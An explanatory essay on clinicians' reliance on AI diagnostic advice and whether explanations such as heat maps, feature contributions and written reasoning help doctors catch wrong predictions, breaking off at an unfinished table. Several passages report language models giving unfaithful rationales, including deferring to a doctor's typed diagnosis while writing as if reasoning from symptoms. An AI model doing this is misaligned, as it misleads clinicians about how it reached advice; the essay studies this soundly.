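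The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations. Doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they couldn't. Many doctors who seem to have accepted a wrong suggestion may therefore have made the same mistake independently. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gap was 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance with so few consultations. Overall, doctors named the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The company that makes the assistant took part in the study, and the doctors without it could not look anything up, as they might in an ordinary clinic.

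Real errors can be as frequent as planted ones if the model is poor. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used a model that reads arm and hand X-rays. It had done well on its own test images but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital. They showed three of those examinations to each of 94 qualified and student radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. The AI's feedback generally improved their accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong. It also did not help the students with X-rays that showed an abnormality.

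*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, the study of Kenyan clinics, comes closest to ordinary practice because the patients were real and harmful advice was fairly rare. Reviewers judged that clinicians had fully adopted 25 and partly adopted 42 of the 67 harmful recommendations that made it into the final notes. The reviewers inferred this from the clinical records, so they could not always tell whether a clinician had followed the model or had already decided on the same treatment.

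## Does a doctor need to know how the model reached its answer?

Many of the clinicians in these experiments saw only a label or a rating. With most image-reading software, nobody could have told them much more. A deep neural network scores an image through calculations with millions of numbers set during training. Researchers call such a model a black box because even its developers can't tell from those numbers why one patient scored high.

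A doctor who could see what a prediction was based on could check it against the patient. Suppose software flags a collapsed lung, and its score comes mostly from a chest drain in the image. The doctor knows that a colleague put the drain in yesterday and now needs to know whether the lung has re-expanded, which the flag doesn't show. If the doctor can't see that the score came from the drain, they know only that the software's result differs from their own judgment. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes this as the reconciliation problem: clinicians who can't follow how a model reached its result have no rational way to resolve a conflict between that result and their own judgment.

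A prediction made on an irrelevant basis provides no evidence, but it may still be correct. A doctor who discards a flag for a collapsed lung still has to examine the patient and the image, as they would without the software, because the lung may be collapsed.

### The asthma rule

The standard example concerns prognosis, not diagnosis. In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. But the team decided the networks were too risky to use on patients, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

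The team was also training a less accurate model made of readable rules. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, this model learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had lowered their risk.

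The neural networks had learned from the same kind of records, so the team assumed that they contained the same asthma pattern. The team could have fixed this, for example by removing asthma from the data, but worried more that the networks might have other faults that nobody could see. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received prompt treatment and therefore looked safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too but could be corrected by changing one weight.

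Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. It again treated asthma as protective, but they could remove or redraw that part of the model. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk, which nobody had noticed in the original project. They suspect these patterns have the same cause as the asthma one.

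Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the asthma rule. Asthmatic patients in those records would also have received intensive care, so the rule would have made the predictions more accurate. Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict who will die under usual care, which includes the intensive care that a doctor would be using the model to assign.

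### Why tested reliability might be enough

The philosopher Alex John London argues that patients need a system that works more than they need one their doctor understands. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without knowing why it works. If an explainable model is less accurate than a black box, choosing it means missing more disease. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice", in a passage quoted by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*.

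Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Only clinical trials showed the theory was wrong.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that doctors are justified in believing a model's result, even without an explanation, if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. Evidence of this reliability includes tests against known answers and experimental data, checks that the results don't depend on a quirk of the model, the system's record in use, and the judgement of experts.

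They also doubt that explanations alone are enough. The explanation of a black box usually comes from a second program, and the doctor has to trust that this program describes the first one correctly. If the second program is just as hard to inspect, the doctor has two unexplained outputs.

Durán and Jongsma don't conclude that doctors should act on every reliable result. A doctor who gets a trustworthy warning that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis still has to decide whether to give antibiotics now, with their side effects, or wait for the first symptoms.

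The comparison with drugs has weaknesses. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, note that aspirin always works in the same way, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. Patients' circumstances change as well. In their example, a model correctly predicts more serious cancer for people who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk is gone, but the model still gives people living nearby the more serious diagnosis, and some of them have unnecessary surgery. Regular testing on new patients should eventually reveal the problem. An explanation might reveal it sooner, because a local doctor who saw that the prediction was based on a postcode might know that the factory had closed.

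### Reliability and the single patient

A model's tested accuracy is an average, so it can't identify the patients for whom the model is wrong.

Some defenders of explanations think the drug comparison fails because a doctor who doesn't know how lithium works still knows what went into the decision to prescribe it, and can ask whether this patient resembles the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reply that the doctor can similarly compare the patient with the people in a black-box model's training data. The reply is sound, but doctors can make this comparison only if developers publish who those people were, and they often don't.

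Doctors can spot most bedside warning signs of an edge case, such as a repeat image that changes the answer, without knowing how the model reached its answer. Knowing this helps most when the image contains a possible shortcut, such as a chest drain, because the image alone doesn't show whether the prediction depended on it.

To compare an odd explanation with other signs of error, we need to know how often each sign appears with wrong predictions and with right ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is wrong for 100 of 1,000 patients, and that its explanation looks odd for 50 of the 100 wrong predictions and 90 of the 900 right ones. An odd explanation then raises the chance of an error from 10% to 36% (50 of 140). If a repeat image changes the answer for 40 of the wrong predictions and 20 of the right ones, a changed answer raises the chance to 67% (40 of 60). The changed answer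 catches fewer errors, but it is a much better reason to reject a particular prediction. A hospital could measure both signs on its own past cases.

### What each kind of explanation can reveal

**Heat maps.** A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, calculates the colours from inside the network. The later layers of the network reduce the image to a set of coarse grids, each of which records where one learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM works out how much the disease score would change if the values in a grid rose slightly, and averages the result across the grid to give that pattern a weight. It then combines the grids:

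heat at a point = (weight 1 × pattern 1 at that point) + (weight 2 × pattern 2 at that point) + …

Finally, it sets negative totals to zero and stretches the grid over the original image. Suppose a pattern with a weight of 2 has a value of 0.9 in the left lung, and another with a weight of 0.1 has a value of 0.8 over a marker in the corner. The heat is 1.8 in the lung and 0.08 at the marker, so the map colours the lung.

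If the colour had fallen on the marker, the doctor would have had good reason to suspect a shortcut. But even when the map colours the right part of the lung, the model may have made a different error, such as mistaking an old scar for a tumour. The map shows which areas raised the score, but not what in those areas raised it. Grad-CAM also leaves out areas that lowered the score overall, so it is a poor guide to why a model missed a disease.

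**Feature contributions.** For a model that uses health records, software can list how much each fact raised or lowered the prediction. A common method, SHAP, starts from the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that and this patient's prediction among the features. To find a feature's share, it measures how much the prediction changes when that feature joins different combinations of the others, and averages the changes. An invented example for a patient with pneumonia might look like this:

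| Feature | Effect on predicted risk of death |
|---|---|
| Average prediction | 10% |
| Age 84 | +8 points |
| Low blood pressure | +12 points |
| High fever | +6 points |
| Asthma | −2 points |
| Prediction for this patient | 34% |

A doctor who read the list carefully would question the asthma entry. Other errors are harder to spot because the entries are misleading. In the pneumonia data, a blood urea value of 0 usually meant nobody had measured it or someone had assumed it was normal. The model associated this value with lower risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look well. An entry with only the words "blood urea: lowers risk" would look like a reassuring test result.

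LIME, another method, makes many small changes to the input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model that holds only for inputs close to this patient's. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a study that applied LIME to three networks that classify brain scans by stage of dementia. All three were more than 82% accurate, but LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each. A doctor looking at one of these maps could not tell whether the networks used different regions or LIME described some of the networks badly.

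Software can also show the earlier patients whom the model treats as most similar to the current one. Typically, the network converts each image into a list of numbers, and a program finds the stored images with the closest lists. In an example from Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, a model diagnoses diabetic eye disease from a picture of the retina, and the doctor sees the most similar earlier picture beside it. The doctor has reason to doubt the prediction if a child's closest matches are all elderly adults, or if an old picture seems mislabeled. But the doctor can't see why the model treats two pictures as similar. They may match because both retinas are bleeding or because the same camera took both pictures.

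A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call chain of thought, or justify its answer afterwards. Doctors can catch invented findings and misread results by checking the individual statements, such as whether the patient's potassium was high or whether the X-ray shows the fluid described. But the text may leave out something that influenced the answer. For example, a model that simply agreed with the diagnosis the doctor typed in may write as if it had reached that diagnosis from the symptoms.

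**Models readable by design.** The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should build models that people can read, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. The 2015 pneumonia model is one example. It gives each feature its own score, adds scores for ten pairs of features, and converts the total into a probability:

total score = baseline + score for age + score for asthma + … + scores for pairs

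probability of death = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total score))

Each feature's score appears as a graph, so a doctor can see, for example, the effect of every body temperature. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and one point would raise a 10% risk to about 23%. The graphs are the model itself, so the doctor doesn't have to rely on a second program's description of it, which could be wrong.

A readable model can still omit the fact that explains a pattern. The asthma graph did not show the role of intensive care, and doctors had to supply that explanation themselves. They looked for one because the pattern contradicted what they knew. They could easily have missed a wrong pattern that agreed with medical opinion.

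Rudin denies that readable models have to be less accurate, and the pneumonia model supports that view for hospital records. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and the original neural networks had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on the same data. But models with many features are hard to read. The pneumonia paper also describes a model that predicted readmission to hospital from nearly 4,000 features, and Caruana and colleagues examined only the six most important terms for each of three patients. Image models are even harder to read, because a graph of how one pixel affects the score would mean nothing to a radiologist.

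### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation can make medical sense and still misdescribe how the model reached its prediction. A faithful explanation reflects what produced the prediction. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, defines a faithful heat map as one that marks all the regions that substantially influence the model's output and no others.

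Rudin argues that no explanation of a black-box model can be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model and could replace it. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring answer that scientists also learn from simplified models, and that a partial explanation is useful if it helps a doctor predict how the output would change with different inputs. This standard is reasonable, but a partial explanation may not meet it.

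One way to test a heat map is to scramble what the network has learned and draw the map again. If the map barely changes, it can't have depended on what the network learned. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods of drawing heat maps fail this test.

Another test covers up the areas that the map marks as important. *Soft-CAM* (2025) divided each image into squares of 33 by 33 pixels, covered the most highlighted squares first, and recorded how far the model's confidence fell after each step. A steep fall suggests that the highlighted areas influenced the prediction. But the test included only images the model had classified correctly, so the results don't show whether the maps are faithful when the model is wrong.

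Covering part of an image can also mislead the tester. A blank square is unlike anything in an ordinary scan, so the model's confidence may fall because of the square itself rather than what it hides. Sara Hooker and colleagues dealt with this by retraining the model with the highlighted features removed. Several highlighting methods did little better than choosing features at random.

Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues tested seven heat-map methods on chest X-rays with ten common conditions and found that the maps located disease less accurately than radiologists did, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. One possible reason is that the maps were only 14 by 14 squares, stretched over images of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, as The Decoder's *Clinical AI widespread method performs poorly in benchmark*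 reports. Each square covered an area about 143 pixels wide, which is coarse for a small nodule. The study can't show whether the maps or the diagnostic models were at fault, though, because if a network diagnoses disease from the wrong part of the image, a faithful map should point to that part.

Researchers test a model's written rationales by changing something and checking whether the answer and the rationale change with it. Miles Turpin and colleagues biased a model's answers by adding features to the questions, and the model's explanations never mentioned those features, according to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026). Arcuschin and colleagues later found that models also justify answers after the fact when the questions are realistic and contain no planted bias, at rates that vary widely between models.

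The same review describes an experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, who deleted individual steps from models' chains of thought. Only about 10% of the steps affected the answer on their own, and deleting steps improved predictions about as often as it harmed them. The experiment was small and used only multiple-choice questions. Like most tests of this kind, it can also miss steps that were part of the model's reasoning. If three findings all point to pneumonia, removing one shouldn't change the diagnosis, even if the model used all three.

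This may help explain an odd result in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of language models for clinical decisions. The evidence that models cited often had less influence on their correct answers than on their incorrect ones. In an easy case, there may be plenty of other evidence for the same answer. The paper also suggests a more worrying possibility, that the model is relying on a memorised pattern, like a student who has learned that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium and is often right without considering the patient in front of them. In either case, a correct diagnosis does not guarantee that the model reached it for the reasons it gave.

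Unfaithful text is easiest to recognise when the model had nothing to reason from. For example, the models that Asadi and colleagues tested described medical images that nobody had attached. When an image is attached and the description is plausible, a doctor can check whether the finding is in the image, but not whether the model used it to reach its answer.

### Can an explanation vouch for one prediction?

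Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods can help people understand how a model behaves in general but can't show whether a single prediction is right. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise the objection that users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular patient, so they fall back on intuition. For example, if software reports an enlarged heart and its heat map highlights the heart, a doctor will naturally assume that the model responded to the heart's size, when it may have responded to a pacemaker wire.

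Cinà and colleagues accept that this is a serious problem for images but think it is less serious for health records, where each entry has a clear meaning. If a list of each entry's contribution to the diagnosis shows that the model treated a worrying blood result as harmless, the doctor can object to that directly. I expect this to work best when the doctor has time to read the list.

Ghassemi recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. The asthma rule illustrates that use better than it illustrates a doctor checking a single prediction. A project team found the rule by reading the whole model before any patient depended on it. A busy doctor reading one patient's list might have overlooked a two-point deduction for asthma.

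An explanation can also make a prediction more persuasive, whether or not the prediction is right. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students in China diagnostic advice from GPT-4 that was right 73.4% of the time. Adding explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Among students who were unsure of their own diagnosis, accuracy fell by 14.4 points when the explained advice was wrong.

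The explanations helped overall because the advice was usually right. Weighting the two effects by how often each occurred gives a net gain of about 1.9 points (the paper reports 3.2, which seems to leave out the losses). On these figures, explanations would improve average accuracy with any model that is right more than about 52% of the time. They would still lower accuracy in edge cases where the model is right less often than that.

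## Do explanations help doctors catch wrong predictions?

In a study by Khanna and colleagues, medical students did better with explained advice when GPT-4 was right and worse when it was wrong. Trials with practising clinicians have had more varied results. In one, heat maps barely reduced the harm from a biased model. In another, wrong advice hardly changed primary care physicians' accuracy, and they did best with no explanation. In a third, radiologists improved most when the AI gave step-by-step reasoning.

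An explanation helps doctors catch errors if it leads them to accept fewer wrong predictions without rejecting too many correct ones. A change in overall accuracy can hide both effects. Differences in how hard the cases were and how good the advice was account for much of the disagreement between trials.

### Heat maps that should have given the model away

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested heat maps on cases in which a wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong drug. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The clinicians saw the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely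 pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

Each clinician judged two patients without AI and six with it, as McKnight's Senior Living reports. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. At random, 226 clinicians also saw heat maps and 231 saw only the predictions. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the published changes from that baseline give these figures:

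| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 64.0% |

Healthcare Dive reports that the biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and that the drop was 2.3 points smaller when they also saw heat maps, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The maps gave clinicians a fair chance to spot the problem. Some highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Low bone density doesn't explain why a patient is short of breath. Even with that clue, the clinicians recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy.

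To benefit from such a map, a clinician has to look at it, recognise that the coloured area is bone, and conclude that the prediction has no sound basis. They then have to find the right diagnosis themselves, after the model has suggested a wrong one. Some may not even look at the map. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) describe an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

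The heat maps may still have helped slightly. On these figures, a model without heat maps does more harm than good once more than about one in five of its predictions are biased, because the 11.3-point losses from biased predictions then outweigh the 2.9-point gains from good ones. With heat maps, that threshold rises to about one in three. But the improvement depends partly on the 2.3 points that may be due to chance, and a hospital would seldom know how many of its model's predictions were biased.

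Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, mixed with three ordinary ones, in a single session. This gave them little chance to notice that the model tended to highlight bone in old people. Someone who used the same model for months might recognise the pattern.

### Physicians with little accuracy to lose

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. They studied 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience. Each physician looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions, with no medical history, and typed in up to three possible diagnoses.

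An image classifier suggested a diagnosis for each photograph. The researchers chose photographs on which it would be right about 79% of the time, although in its own tests it had averaged only 48% across the four main diseases in the study. Each physician saw its suggestions in one of four formats:

- the diagnosis and the classifier's confidence, with no explanation
- the same with a heat map
- the same with similar photographs of the suggested disease
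- the same with written reasons

Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's suggestion raised that by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was largest when physicians saw only the prediction (25.8 points) and smallest when it came with written reasons (17.7 points), though this difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed in any format.

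The evidence does not fully support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that medical expertise protected the physicians from bad advice, or Columbia DBMI's description of that expertise as a firewall. If the physicians would have been right without the AI about 11.5% of the time on the photographs it got wrong, their accuracy on those photographs could fall by only 11.5 percentage points, even if every physician copied every error.

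Physicians' accuracy scores can also stay the same even when they often adopt the AI's wrong predictions. Suppose a patient has eczema, but the physician first diagnoses ringworm and then switches to Lyme disease because the AI suggests it. Both diagnoses are wrong, so the score doesn't change, but the patient may now get antibiotics they don't need.

Members of the public started with much higher accuracy, so wrong predictions could lower it further. In the same project, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, and were right 69.7% of the time without AI. Wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by 14.6 percentage points with no explanation and by 21.1 points with written reasons. Correct predictions raised it by 8.6 points with no explanation and by 13.4 points with written reasons. Written reasons gave the best overall result, but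 only because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 photographs.

The 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This is better evidence that experience helps than a comparison of results across the two tasks, which were very different.

The physicians also often failed to use correct advice. The AI was right about 79% of the time, but the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 33% of the time after they saw its suggestion. The correct disease was among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time. Many physicians seem to have listed the AI's answer as a possibility but ranked a wrong answer of their own first.

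#### The written reasons came from a different model

The researchers gave the classifier's diagnosis to a separate model, GPT-4V (an early version of GPT-4 that could read images), and asked it to explain why that diagnosis fitted the photograph. When the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V's explanation therefore supported the wrong diagnosis and couldn't show why the classifier had chosen it.

In one example, the classifier misclassified a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by describing the mole's uneven shape, colour and border as signs of cancer. These features were partly visible in the photograph, so a reader who checked the explanation against the image would have found some support for it.

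With written reasons, however, the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08). This benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. It could matter in a clinic, because a physician who is rightly unsure can send the patient to a dermatologist. Xu and colleagues suggest that the physicians thought harder about the case because they were wary of the text.

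#### Seeing the AI's answer first

Half of the physicians gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's first. Xu and colleagues counted a participant as fully deferential if they were wrong on every photograph the AI got wrong. Among physicians who received written reasons, the share who were fully deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis first, the largest increase for any format.

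The measure is crude because each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions. Someone with an 11.5% chance of getting each photograph right would miss them all about three times in four, even without looking at the AI's answer. Random assignment should have spread those physicians evenly between the two orders, so the comparison is still informative. But each of the trial's eight combinations of format and order had only about 19 physicians, so a 19-point difference is about four people.

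Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders. The order effect is plausible, and members of the public shifted the same way, but that result could also be due to chance. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

#### Photographs that only one side got right

AI did better than the physicians when the signs of disease were subtle, but struggled when the disease looked atypical or the image contained something unexpected. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that people did much better than the AI on these edge cases. This is an encouraging sign that doctors can contribute most where the model is weakest. The evidence is tentative, though, because the researchers chose photographs that the AI got wrong and the largest number of people got right.

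### Step-by-step reasoning and ranked lists

The strongest evidence for written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image, and had them type in a diagnosis. One group worked without AI, and three others saw advice from a 2024 version of GPT-4, in different formats.

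| GPT-4's advice | GPT-4 right | Change in radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with brief reasons or none | 15 of 20 | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses, with reasons | 13 of 20 (first on the list) | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | +12.2 points | 30% |

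(The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's stated reasons were medically correct.)

Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy because it helped radiologists recognise when GPT-4 was wrong. Their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Step-by-step reasoning was about three times as long as the plain answer but did not help radiologists catch more errors. The published percentages imply that they followed 28 of 92 wrong diagnoses (30%) with step-by-step reasoning and 34 of 120 (28%) with the plain answer.

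So most of the improvement must have come from somewhere else. GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when the researchers asked it to reason step by step. Radiologists followed about nine in ten of its correct diagnoses, so the extra one could have raised their accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. That could explain more than half of the 7.2-point advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the plain answer.

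Radiologists also seem to have accepted more of the correct diagnoses when the model gave step-by-step reasoning. They followed 91% to 94% of them, compared with 81% to 90% when it gave a plain answer. Rejecting fewer correct diagnoses benefits patients, but it is a different benefit from catching the model's mistakes.

In one case, the format changed which diagnoses GPT-4 suggested. A 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket and growths in her liver. She had melanoma that had started in the eye. GPT-4's step-by-step answer named it, but its ranked list put a different kind of spreading cancer first and didn't include melanoma. Radiologists who saw the list therefore had less helpful advice, regardless of how it was explained.

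To separate the effect of the format from the quality of the advice, the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and reasons were correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning still had about 1.7 times the odds of being right as those who saw the plain answer. In a separate analysis that adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage over the plain answer was no longer statistically significant.

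Spitzer and colleagues also separately analyzed the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and reasons were equally right or wrong in every format. In these cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with the plain answer and 95.8% with the ranked list, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this analysis excludes the cases in which the format of the advice mattered most.

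The comparison's percentages are consistent with a set of just eight cases, and accuracy was so high that GPT-4 was probably right on all of them. If so, the comparison can't show whether any format helps a doctor catch a mistake.

#### Why the ranked list did so badly

Doctors list possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon, but here the list seems to have had the opposite effect. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, the correct one was second on the list. Radiologists still chose the first diagnosis most of the time.

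Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop thinking of other diseases because a list of five looks complete. That may explain cases like the eye melanoma, where the answer was missing, but not why radiologists passed over a correct diagnosis that was on the list. In the published example, GPT-4 labelled its first choice the best fit and gave reasons why the others were less likely. If the correct diagnosis came second on a list like that, the radiologist would have read reasons to think it less likely than the first.

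The three formats produced different mistakes, so the errors at the top of the ranked list with reasons may also have been more plausible. There were seven wrong cases for the list, five for the plain answer and four for step-by-step reasoning, so a few plausible errors could change the percentages substantially. The gap is still large enough to make the list look like a risky default.

### When the explanation is accurate but the diagnosis is wrong

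In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of unequal advice by taking all predictions from the same image classifier. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. The AI suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time.

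Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. Written explanations made participants agree with the AI more often, which made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On wrong predictions, participants given only text were 6.2 points less accurate than those given heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those given both.

Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, separately from whether the AI's suggestion was right. A description of a hazy patch in the lower left lung can be accurate even if the patch isn't pneumonia. When the AI was wrong but its explanation was mostly accurate, people who read it were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than people who had no explanation.

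Heat maps also misled participants, and lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, when a good map accompanied a wrong prediction or a poor map accompanied a correct one. When good explanations accompanied correct predictions and poor ones accompanied wrong predictions, participants did best with text and heat maps together, scoring 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with heat maps alone.

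An explanation can expose an error only if the explanation itself looks wrong. When a model mistakes an old scar for a tumour, the heatmap and the written explanation can both be accurate, and then neither exposes the mistake.

Poor heat maps helped Kayser's participants notice wrong predictions, but the maps of irrelevant bone helped Jabbour's clinicians very little. The tasks may explain the difference. Kayser's participants had to decide only whether one suggested finding was present, and after each X-ray they rated how useful the explanation had been in judging the AI. The researchers also doubled the pay of the top fifth of performers. These conditions encouraged people to study the explanations. Jabbour's clinicians were weighing three diseases against a whole set of clinical facts, as they would on a ward.

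Studying an explanation also takes time. Participants spent an average of 36 seconds on an X-ray with no explanation and 43 seconds on one with text and a heat map, a difference of almost 12 minutes over 100 X-rays.

Choosing the format that doctors preferred would have led to the wrong choice, because the written explanations they ranked highest also led them to accept the most errors. They ranked heat maps lowest, below no explanation at all. They thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, though the researchers had made all four models equally accurate.

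### Most studies measure something else

Researchers have mostly asked clinicians for their opinions of AI explanations. Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies, published up to November 2025, in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations for medical images. About three quarters of the studies that explicitly measured understanding or trust reported that explanations improved it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found that they made matters worse, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

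In one of the unfavourable studies, 10 clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even on cases that the researchers had deliberately misclassified. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the system gave them more detail.

The two favourable studies used displays designed to make clinicians question the AI's diagnosis. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases for comparison. This approach makes sense because evidence against a diagnosis gives the doctor something specific to check, but the studies had only 10 and 16 participants.

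Ud Din and colleagues consider explanations based on examples more promising than heat maps, but the choice of examples probably matters. Xu and colleagues showed only photographs that shared the AI's suggested diagnosis, so the examples supported the prediction even when it was wrong. Among members of the public, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 17.0 points with these photographs, slightly more than the 14.6 points with no explanation.

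Larger studies of heat maps mostly support Jabbour's findings. In one, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The small gain from heat maps could be due to chance, and 31% of the changes the neurosurgeons made in response to them were mistakes. In another study, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heat maps did not reduce their reliance on incorrect AI suggestions, even when the researchers added numerical measurements.

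Explanations that use a specialty's own criteria may do somewhat better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 didn't change. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations of this kind also made dermatologists trust the system more and feel surer of their diagnoses. Dermatologists could trust the system more and be more accurate on average while still accepting more of its mistakes.

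### Comparing the trials

A trial could answer the question more directly by showing every group the same predictions, right and wrong, and changing only the explanation. The doctors would need to be accurate enough without AI that wrong predictions could measurably worsen their diagnoses. They would record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the researchers would count how often each doctor then adopted a wrong AI diagnosis. None of the main trials combined all these features. Jabbour and colleagues measured accuracy rather than how often doctors adopted wrong diagnoses, Xu and colleagues tested physicians who were usually wrong already, and Spitzer and colleagues compared explanation formats that came with different advice. Kayser and colleagues kept the predictions equal but had no group without AI.

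The table's unaided accuracy for Spitzer's trial is an estimate based on how often radiologists followed correct step-by-step advice and on the researchers' statement that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group.

| Trial | Task | Accuracy without AI | Model accuracy | Format and effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
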